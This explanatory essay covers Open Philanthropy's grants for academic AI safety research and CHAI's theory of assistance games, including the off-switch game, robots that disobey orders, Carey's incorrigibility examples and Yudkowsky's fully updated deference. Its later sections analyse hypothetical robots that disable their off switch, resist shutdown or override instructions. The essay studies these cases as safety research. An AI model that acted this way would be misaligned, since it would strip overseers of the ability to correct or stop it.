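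Open Philanthropy reported giving BERI $1,126,160 in February 2022 to set up a computing cluster for CHAI and hire a part-time administrator to help run it. It also reported a later grant of $500,000 over two years for stipends, software and computing for CHAI's interns. The five BERI grants total about $3 million. Together with the three direct grants, they bring the support for CHAI to about $20.7 million, although some of the BERI money paid for BERI's own staff.

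In late 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of grants to Berkeley showed no direct grant to CHAI after the 2021 renewal, which was due to run until about the start of 2026. Newer grants went to individual Berkeley labs. Dragan's lab received $775,000 in February 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. Three months later, Jacob Steinhardt's lab received $2,587,634 over three years for computing power, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*.

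### A planning grant and what followed

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $25,000 planning grant to pay for the time Stanford professor Percy Liang would spend working out a larger project, for which he did not yet have a full proposal. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant* shows that the larger grant was still undecided. Without such a payment, a busy professor might reasonably decline to spend weeks on discussions that might not lead to a grant.

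The larger grant followed in July: $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and about three graduate students. Liang planned to spend about 20 percent of his research time on the project. Open Philanthropy asked him to describe the problems he wanted to study, why they mattered and how he might make progress. He expected to choose among four topics:

- making learning systems resist adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to cause a mistake;
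- verifying that the software of a learning system correctly implements its design;
- building systems that can tell when they do not know the answer;
- using language, such as English, to tell a system what its goals are.

Liang argued that researchers could test progress on these topics by experiment, and that the general principles were reasonably likely to apply to far more advanced systems. He accepted that the second claim would be much harder to check. He also hoped the work would clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning related to catastrophic risks, which might draw more researchers to the subject.

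Two technical advisers reviewed the proposal and recommended the grant, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts. Open Philanthropy chose to leave these disagreements unresolved. Dewey had once doubted a line of research that Liang favored but later came to see its value, so there was a precedent for Liang being right. The plan was for a detailed review about every six months, with informal conversations as often as once a month.

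At the end of the four years, Open Philanthropy would consider the quality of Liang's research, what he planned to do next and how well the project had brought students into the field. It thought the most likely reason not to renew would be that Liang decided alignment was a poor fit for him or his students. In 2021 it recommended another $1,500,000 over three years, which raised his average funding from about $334,000 a year to $500,000.

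### Montreal

Yoshua Bengio helped lead the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (Mila), which Open Philanthropy (2017) considered one of the very best academic deep learning labs. Because Mila was already fairly well funded, Open Philanthropy set the size of the grant by asking how much more the researchers could use productively on AI safety. Bengio said $400,000 a year, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, two Mila researchers at McGill University, said $200,000 a year between them. Open Philanthropy agreed to both amounts for four years, which came to $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators and $800,000 for Pineau and Precup.

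Open Philanthropy was drawn mainly by the people who passed through Bengio's lab. It believed that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time there before moving to other universities or companies. Those who became interested in safety while in Montreal might take that interest with them. Open Philanthropy also found that Bengio's views on safety overlapped considerably with its own.

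Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reservations about parts of Bengio's research plan. Open Philanthropy was not especially worried, because it expected experts to disagree in such a new field, and it would have considered the grant worthwhile even if he had followed the plan exactly. It did not require him to do so, because it wanted his students to be free to try their own ideas and to discuss them with its advisers and other grantees.

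Open Philanthropy said it would probably not renew the $2.4 million grant in 2020 if Bengio was spending half or more of the money on research that Open Philanthropy did not find particularly promising. It would probably renew if the research was going well and the two sides had come to understand each other better. The planned checks were light for a grant of this size. Staff would visit Montreal in the first few months, speak with Bengio after six months, and then speak with him every year.

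Open Philanthropy later gave Mila $2,000,000 over two years for AI safety research. Its brief description of that grant does not mention the 2017 grant or the test Open Philanthropy had set for renewing it.

### Two projects by Berkeley professors

Open Philanthropy also funded Berkeley projects outside the CHAI grant, even when CHAI professors ran them. Dragan ran one with Sergey Levine, who worked on robots that learn by trial and error. They received a four-year grant of $1,450,016 in October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*. Each professor would spend about 20 percent of their time on the project, and four graduate students would work with them.

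Levine and Dragan, in *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, proposed testing whether the problems that theorists expected from badly specified goals already appeared in real robots. They reasoned that a simple goal leaves more room for abuse as the robot's surroundings become more complex, so experiments in very simple settings might miss the problem. In one possible test, a robot would deliver a container of liquid. If its goal referred only to the container, it might pour out the liquid first because an empty container is easier to carry.

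They also planned to stop robots or guide their movements during a task, to see whether the robots would learn ways around this interference. They would record how inexperienced people tried to correct a robot, including their words and gestures, and use the results to design better controls. Levine's earlier work had produced a mild example of unexpected behavior. A robot that chose its own practice objects found a good way to pick up rubber erasers early on, and afterward it overwhelmingly chose erasers.

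Abbeel, another CHAI professor, worked with the machine learning researcher Aviv Tamar on the second project. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* lists two grants in November 2018 totaling $1,145,000 over three years. Abbeel and Tamar planned to use generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, to make other systems more robust and their decisions easier to understand. The money would pay for PhD students and summer undergraduates.

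Open Philanthropy funded Levine and Dragan through two gifts. American universities often charge less overhead on gifts than on research grants, and donors usually have less say over how researchers spend the money. This suited Open Philanthropy, which wanted professors to be able to change direction.

### A small gift

In 2018 Open Philanthropy also gave $100,000 to Stanford for research on machine learning security by Professor Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramèr. Security researchers look for the worst thing a system can do, while ordinary tests usually measure its average performance. Open Philanthropy considered the security approach a promising way to check that a system had learned the right behavior in general and would not fail on unusual inputs.

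Open Philanthropy made the gift because it considered Tramèr a very strong student already doing excellent work, and because it expected machine learning security to be very important for AI safety. It also thought more money for neighboring subjects might move the wider field in a good direction, and called the gift "a small nudge". Tramèr did not have to change subject or describe his research as AI safety. This avoided the risk that researchers would relabel their work to win a grant, but it also makes the effect of the money hard to identify, since Tramèr was already doing the work.

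### Fellowships for PhD students

The Open Phil AI Fellowship, which began in 2018, supported students directly instead of through a professor's grant. In May of that year Open Philanthropy chose seven people from more than 180 applicants and committed about $1,245,000 over five years, or roughly $178,000 each. The total was an estimate because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain.

Open Philanthropy selected the 2018 fellows for their academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in putting the long-term effects of AI at the center of their research, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. Not all of them worked on safety in a narrow sense. Aditi Raghunathan at Stanford wanted to make machine learning provably reliable, and Felix Berkenkamp in Zurich worked on robots that learn safely. Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon had built Libratus,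 the first AI system to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Jon Gauthier at MIT studied how people learn and understand language.

Fellows could decide for themselves which research was most valuable. Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year, hoping they would form a community and learn from one another. It chose ten more fellows in 2020, four in 2021 and eleven in 2022, at a total cost of about $5.1 million.

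In 2018 Open Philanthropy also spent about $159,000 over two years to support two AI researchers through a separate scholarship program, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)*. The money covered tuition, living expenses and travel during their degrees.

### The grants together

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Length, if stated | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
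| August 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launch the center |
| March 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $25,000 | | Plan a larger project |
| July 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 | 4 years | Research on AI safety and alignment |
| July 2017 | Yoshua Bengio's group, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, Montreal | $2,400,000 | 4 years | Technical research on AI risks |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | | Staff and services for CHAI |
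| October 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 | 4 years | Badly specified goals in robots |
| May 2018 | Seven PhD fellows | $1,245,000 (estimate) | 5 years | Support promising students and build a community |
| 2018 | Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr, Stanford | $100,000 | | Machine learning security |
| November 2018 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | $1,145,000 | 3 years | Generative models for robustness and interpretability |
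| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | | Machine learning engineers for CHAI |
| November 2019 | CHAI | $200,000 | 2 years | Graduate student and postdoc research |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | 2 years | Researchers and other support for CHAI |
| December 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1,111,000 | 3 years | Students working on robustness, value learning and related topics |
| **Total** | | **$15,928,056** | | |

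The total leaves out the two scholarships and any fellows chosen after 2018. About $10.8 million, or 68 percent, went to Berkeley or to BERI for its work with CHAI, although CHAI also had members at Cornell and Michigan. Montreal received 15 percent and the two Stanford groups 9 percent. Dragan and Abbeel, both members of CHAI, also shared a separate grant.

The grants for individual projects were similar in annual size. Liang, Bengio's group, Levine and Dragan, Abbeel and Tamar, and Steinhardt all received between about $334,000 and $400,000 a year. Liang's grant paid for about three students and some of his own time, and Levine and Dragan planned to employ four students. The amounts seem to reflect the cost of a small research team more than a judgment about whose ideas were best.

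### How Open Philanthropy selected people

The fellowship had many applicants, but Open Philanthropy found professors mostly through conversations. It had spoken with Russell for years. It met Bengio and several of his students during its talks with machine learning researchers, formed a good impression, and asked its technical advisers about him. Dewey was the investigator for at least eight of the thirteen grants in the table, so his judgment and contacts mattered a great deal.

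Open Philanthropy gave more weight to agreement about the purpose of the work than to agreement about the research. It was "highly confident" that Liang shared its interests and values, and it praised Bengio for a similar outlook, yet its advisers disagreed with both men about particular projects. This is a sensible way to fund a young field if the funder does not trust its own technical opinions. But a professor who doubted the whole case for working on advanced AI would have had little chance of a grant, however useful their criticism might have been.

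### Conflicts of interest

The December 2019 grant to Jacob Steinhardt raises the clearest question about conflicts of interest. He had recently become an assistant professor at Berkeley, but he had known Open Philanthropy for years. In its August 2015 record of a conversation about computer security, Open Philanthropy (2015) listed him as both a Stanford graduate student and its own "Science Advisor". He was also one of the friends who had shaped Karnofsky's views on when transformative AI might arrive, and he helped review MIRI's research in 2016.

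Steinhardt's role at Open Philanthropy went beyond occasional advice. Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* lists Open Philanthropy as a former employer. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* describes him as both a Berkeley assistant professor and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The two roles may have overlapped, but the Hertz biography may be out of date, and it does not establish that he was still an adviser when he received the grant.

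Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* gives the amount as $1,111,000 over three years. The money was for students working on robustness, value learning, ways of combining different people's preferences, and other areas of machine learning. Open Philanthropy's description adds that Dewey investigated the grant and that Berkeley staff reviewed the text before publication. It does not mention that Steinhardt had worked for or advised Open Philanthropy, or whether anyone took steps to manage the conflict of interest.

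None of this shows that the grant was improper. Berkeley had chosen Steinhardt for its faculty, and his yearly funding was in line with what other professors received. Open Philanthropy had named him as an adviser in earlier publications, so it was not hiding the connection. In a field this small, the people best able to advise a funder were often also strong candidates for its grants. Still, the grant description could easily have mentioned the relationship, and someone who read only that description would have had no reason to ask about it.

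Open Philanthropy did not name the two technical advisers who reviewed Liang's 2017 grant proposal. Steinhardt was one of its advisers in that period, and Liang supervised his PhD, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), a biography for a conference in Singapore. A student should not help decide whether his supervisor gets $1.3 million. There is no evidence that Steinhardt was one of the two reviewers, but outsiders cannot rule it out without the names.

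Other ties were weaker. Dewey had published with Russell before joining Open Philanthropy, which did not mention this when it explained the CHAI grant. Raghunathan, one of the first fellows, was Liang's student, so Open Philanthropy was supporting both of them. Such overlaps are common when a funder returns to the same labs. They can be useful because the funder already knows the people, but they also reduce the number of independent opinions behind its decisions. Steinhardt had helped Open Philanthropy decide which kinds of safety research looked promising, and it later paid him to do research of a kind it had come to favor. Even if both sides acted in good faith, it would have been useful to know who else had assessed the proposal.

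## The theory behind the Berkeley center: machines uncertain about what people want

Russell launched CHAI to develop the idea that a machine should try to give people what they want, but start out unsure what that is and learn it from what they do. His group at Berkeley turned this idea into mathematical models and proved several results about them. The best known is that, under certain conditions, such a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off. The proof is only a few lines long, and most of the later debate has been about the conditions.

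### The standard model and Russell's alternative

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, a designer writes down a goal and the machine pursues it. This works well if the goal is complete and correct, but often it isn't. Russell's textbook describes a vacuum robot that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Russell (2020) gave a larger example in *2020 Progress Report*, CHAI's account of its first four years. Many of the systems that choose what people see on social media pursue a fixed goal, such as keeping users engaged, and he blamed them for pushing people toward extremes.

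CHAI proposed to replace the standard model with three principles:

1. The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer.
2. The machine is explicitly uncertain about what they prefer.
3. Human behavior provides evidence of those preferences.

The standard model is then a special case, in which the machine is already certain of the goal. The third principle matters as much as the second, because uncertainty changes a machine's behavior only if the machine can expect to learn more about its goal, for example by asking a question or seeing someone reach for the off switch. Otherwise, it can do equally well by pursuing the average of all the possible goals.

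### From watching people to working with them

Russell helped develop inverse reinforcement learning in the late 1990s. The method infers a person's goal from their behavior and expresses it as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for better ones. It usually assumes that the person acts as well as possible, or nearly so. Many reward functions can explain the same behavior, so the method also needs a way to choose among them.

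Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning for alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee might learn to want coffee for itself instead of learning to get it for the person. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximizing the person's reward. The second problem, the assumption that people act efficiently, causes more trouble, because someone who makes coffee as fast as possible is a poor teacher. The person would be more helpful if they explained the steps and showed the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot should be able to ask what a button does.

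Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley graduate student, and his co-authors Dragan, Abbeel and Russell therefore described the problem as a game for two players, a person (H) and a robot (R). They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states *S*, the situations the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each player, *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ;
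- a transition rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), which gives the probability of each next state *s*′ after both players act in state *s*;
- a set Θ of possible values for a parameter *θ*, which describes what the person wants;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), which both players share;
- a prior *P*₀(*s*₀, *θ*), which gives the probability of each starting state and value of *θ*;
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

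The game starts with a state and a value of *θ* drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees *θ*. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, observe what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …. Sharing the reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

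Games in which two players hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve. An assistance game is easier because *θ* is the only private information. The robot's current probabilities for the possible values of *θ* summarize everything useful it has learned, and Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that this reduces the game to a problem for a single decision maker who cannot see the whole situation. Such problems are still difficult, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational.

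The basic game has only one person, so it also leaves out conflicts between people. By 2020 CHAI had begun to study how a machine should act for several people, and had a result on combining their preferences when they disagree about the facts.

The CIRL paper appeared in June 2016, two months before Open Philanthropy recommended the grant that launched CHAI. Its acknowledgments don't mention Open Philanthropy. They do mention CHAI, but that may have been added in a later revision. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described two pieces of work that came after the grant, the off-switch game and inverse reward design, as examples of the same kind of game.

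### Why a person should teach

The CIRL paper gives a small example where the best way to do a job is a bad way to teach it. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is between 0 and 1. The robot at first treats every value of *θ* as equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

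Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that both are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

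In total, starting with two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − *θ*), while starting with one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. One of each is best when *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if *θ* were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. For the first half of each run, a simulated person steered while the robot observed. The robot then started again from a random position and moved by itself. One version of the person collected as much reward as possible, while the other gave up some reward to follow a path from which the robot could learn more about the whole grid. The researchers compared the two on 500 random sets of preferences, using grids with 3 or 10 features that affected the reward.

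The robot learned more from the teacher on all three of the paper's measures. One was regret, the reward the robot lost because it had not learned the preferences exactly. The teacher's advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. In the paper's illustrated example, the person who simply collected reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher visited both valuable areas.

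In a second test, the researchers varied how competent the robot expected the person to be. The robot did best when it expected someone good but imperfect. A robot that expected random behavior learned nothing, and one that expected perfection had trouble distinguishing preferences that would lead to the same path.

No real people took part in these tests, and the simulated teacher chose its path to suit the robot's learning method, which most users would not understand. The result is still a useful warning to designers, because many learning methods assume that people demonstrate a task as efficiently as they can. Someone who knows that a robot is watching has a reason to be less efficient if that may teach the robot more.

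### The off-switch game

In November 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used the new model in *The Off-Switch Game* to study a machine that can disable its own off switch. They thanked CHAI and Open Philanthropy for support, along with the Future of Life Institute, the National Science Foundation and a Berkeley research center on self-driving.

A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. It can do one of three things:

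- act at once without giving the person a chance to stop it, which is worth *U*;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

If the robot decides alone, it can either act or switch itself off, so the most it can expect is max(E[*U*], 0), where E means the expected value, or average. If it waits, a rational person will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0:

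E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The same reasoning explains why free information never makes a rational decision maker worse off. Here the information is the person's decision about the switch.

For example, suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4. Waiting is worth 7, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. Waiting is better only because the person's decision depends on *U*. If the robot were switched off at random, it would do at least as well by deciding alone.

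People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 3*e*, or 7 − 10*e*. This falls to 4 when *e* is 0.3, so the robot defers only while the person is wrong less than 30 percent of the time. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, it defers only while *e* is below 1 − *p*, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts without waiting.

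Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a more realistic kind of error, in which people are more likely to choose badly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to wait is:

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows the action, and *π*′(*U*) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules what the robot would have done. The robot has more reason to wait if it is very uncertain, or if the person's decisions closely follow the value of the action. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has very little reason to wait, because there is little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgment, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

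A designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is not very useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### A robot that is wrongly certain

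Now suppose the robot is certain that *U* is +10, although the true probability is still 0.7. It calculates that acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 − 10*e*.

| Person's error rate | Uncertain robot: value of waiting (acting is worth 4) | Wrongly certain robot: value of waiting (acting is worth 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 1% | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 6 | 9 |
| 30% | 4 | 7 |
| 40% | 3 | 6 |

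The certain robot gains nothing by waiting if the person never errs, and waiting looks like a loss if the person can err at all. With an error rate of only 1 percent, the robot acts at once and the person gets 4 on average, when waiting would have given 6.9. The robot calculates correctly from wrong starting beliefs, which the off-switch proof takes as given.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a later reworking of the game, summarizes the original result similarly. A robot has less reason to leave the switch alone if it is too certain about what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

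### Learning from orders

The off-switch game does not specify how the robot forms its beliefs. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's preferences from their orders. At each step the person gives an order, and the robot can either obey or do what it thinks the person would prefer. Always obeying is best if the person always gives the best possible order. But if the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that works out the preferences behind them can do better by sometimes disobeying.

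In the simulations, the robot chose among 10 actions, and the person's preferences depended on 10 features of each action. The robot obeyed less as it learned these preferences, until it followed orders only when they were the best choice. It eventually gained the most from people who gave poor orders, although it took longer to learn from them.

These results depend on the robot knowing which features could matter to people. When the researchers left some out, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it needed to but still did better in the end. It is therefore much safer to include too many features than too few.

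Milli and her co-authors also found an advantage in a simple method called maximum likelihood, which picks the preferences that make the person's orders most probable. A robot using it would obey almost any sensible first order, without needing to know how error-prone the person is. This provides a rough check on the robot's assumptions. In one simulation, the robot obeyed its first ten orders and worked out whether it would have obeyed each one had that order come first. If the answer was often no, the robot had probably missed something, so it kept obeying. With this check, it did better when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

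The paper concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of making them obedient. In his 2020 report, Russell warned that if the most useful machine is one that sometimes disobeys, companies under pressure to make efficient products will tend to build machines that ignore some of their users' instructions.

### Learning from a badly written goal

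Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should take those situations into account and treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wants. The paper's acknowledgments list CHAI and Open Philanthropy among its funders.

The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot that has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer, Alice, prefers it to stay off the grass and writes a reward function accordingly. She forgets about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot later encounters lava, it may go straight through if it follows her function literally.

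The proposed method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behavior in the training environment. If *w* is the function Alice wrote and *w*\* is the one she really wants, then:

P(*w* | *w*\*) ∝ exp(*β* × the true value, under *w*\*, of the behavior that *w* produces in training)

The number *β* measures how good the robot expects Alice to be at writing reward functions. The robot then infers the probable values of *w*\* from *w*. A function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behavior in training, so the robot should consider them equally likely.

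The robot also has to act on this uncertainty. Pursuing the average of the possible functions would ignore it, so the researchers had the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of those functions.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, with no lava, while the test maps were 5 percent lava. The robot using the method entered the lava less often than one that followed the written reward function literally. In another version, two sensors that had always agreed during training disagreed about lava, which one of them misidentified as the target. The robot headed for a target that both sensors recognized.

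The harder tests did not label the terrain and gave the robot only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still worked well when Alice's reward function used those numbers directly. Both robots did worse when the reward function relied on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The program sometimes misclassified lava as the target, which misled the robot that took the function literally. Inference was harder for the robot using inverse reward design because it had to work from terrain the program had already sorted.

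The researchers acknowledged that a robot planning for the worst case avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They also acknowledged that the method needs a reasonable approximation of the true reward function among the possibilities it considers, which were all simple weighted sums. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the robot ask its designer to compare reward functions, choosing the most informative questions. This version performed substantially better in test environments.

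### Ryan Carey's criticism

Both 2017 papers found that a robot can learn the right thing only if its assumptions allow for it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) used this point to object to the off-switch result. MIRI, the nonprofit whose research Open Philanthropy had doubted, supported his work. Carey asked whether a machine would be corrigible, meaning that it would cooperate when people tried to correct it or shut it down, even if its program contained an error.

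In his main example, *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52*θ*, which is 2 if *θ* is 0 and −50 if *θ* is 1. There is a 10 percent chance that the program contains a plus sign where there should be a minus. A robot with this error calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52*θ*, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it.

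In 5 percent of cases, the robot has the error and *θ* is 1. Each of these cases loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so they lose on average however well they play. Adding an off switch does not help. The faulty robot values shutdown at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54, so it ignores the instruction to shut down.

This robot resembles the one that was wrongly certain about *U*. It may still be unsure about *θ*, but the same action is best under both possibilities, so nothing it learns about *θ* can affect what it does.

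Carey tried several repairs. Programming the robot to shut down on command, regardless of its other calculations, makes the game worth playing. The person asks for the safe action and shuts the robot down if it takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 1 in 90 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But the robot will avoid the off switch if it can reach its goal that way. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Another repair sets the reward equal to what the robot would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

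Carey chose numbers that make a single error disastrous, and his examples don't show how common such errors would be. But they do expose a weakness in the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot interprets the evidence correctly, because people need an off switch most when something in the program has gone wrong. Carey argued that safety should depend on something much smaller, such as one carefully checked piece of the program. A test like the one in the obedience paper would help only with the kinds of error it can detect.

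CHAI accepted the main point. Russell wrote in 2020 that a machine with a misspecified prior could wrongly conclude that it knew people's preferences perfectly, and could then resist shutdown. He claimed only that the off-switch paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem and made it easier to see which assumptions mattered. That is a fair account of what the theorem achieved, and it is much weaker than a guarantee that an uncertain machine will always let people switch it off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey of risks that CHAI listed among its own research, also cites Carey's result.

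### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI raised an objection that applies even without a programming error. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, he supposes that a machine thinks any of three goals could be the right one and believes that people know which it is. If people try to switch it off, it can infer that it has been pursuing the wrong goal and that they might do better without it. So far, his argument agrees with the off-switch result.

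But the machine could instead avoid shutdown, learn all it can by observing people, and then pursue the right goal itself. A machine more capable than people would expect this to work better than leaving the job to them. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer to them, and if it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown.

Suppose the robot in the numerical example can also disable its switch, find out whether *U* is +10 or −10, and then decide. If finding out reduces the value by *c*, this option is worth 7 − *c*, while waiting for the person is worth 7 − 10*e*, so the robot will investigate whenever *c* is less than 10*e*. With an error rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth 6, and if *c* is 0.5, investigating is worth 6.5. The person also does better this way if the robot finds the right answer. The danger is that the robot might settle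 on the wrong answer after it has disabled the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this gap in 2016. They wrote that a robot with other sources of information might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide whether to act.

Yudkowsky considers some repairs. A designer could make the machine believe that observing people would teach it nothing, but then it would have no reason to learn from their attempt to switch it off. The designer could instead make some of the machine's uncertainty impossible to resolve, but the machine would eventually learn all it could and pursue the average of the remaining goals, as if it had a fixed goal from the start. Anyone who knew how to write a prior that reliably led to human values would have solved the larger problem and have little need for an off switch.

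Russell and Yudkowsky discussed the argument on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He said a machine with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that observing might itself do harm, so an uncertain machine would let people decide whether it should continue. He also argued that even if the prior left out people's exact preferences, a goal that gave them 99.9 percent of what they could have had would probably be far better than anything they could achieve alone.

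Yudkowsky answered that the machine would stop learning once more evidence was no longer worth gathering, even if it was still uncertain. He expected that, under any rule people currently know how to write, the machine would still be far from human values at that point. The blog's author concluded that the two men disagreed mainly about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody could correct.

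Russell is right that a broad enough prior would remove much of the danger. But nobody has written down a prior that covers everything people might want, and Carey argued that calculating with one would be intractable. The 99.9 percent figure assumes that the machine's goal is already close to the right one in the results it would produce. A goal can look nearly right and fail this test. Alice's reward function, for example, was correct about every kind of terrain except the one she forgot. Yudkowsky showed that uncertainty alone does not guarantee that a machine will accept correction, but he has not proved that every rule people can write would end so badly.

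### Later theory

A prior that includes the right answer may not be enough in the short run. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point the person can put a block on top or at the side. For the shape the person wants, only the side is a good move. The other shape needs both blocks, so both moves are equally good.

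Suppose the robot expects the person simply to build well, and starts with probability *b* on the right shape. The person is certain to put a block at the side if they want that shape, and does so with probability one half otherwise. After seeing a block there, the robot's probability for the right shape is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* is less than one third, this is still below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and builds the same wrong shape, so no move by the person can prevent it.

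A robot that expects the person to teach can avoid this. It treats the block at the side as a signal, because someone who wanted the other shape could have put the block on top. Lazarski and Fisac proved that this reasoning settles the question in one step for a certain class of assistance games, and confirmed it in block-building simulations. This result means the teaching behavior in the original CIRL paper serves a safety purpose, because teaching lets a person correct a robot that starts with the wrong idea.

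Researchers at CHAI, including Russell, found another limit by dropping the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the available code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

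| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

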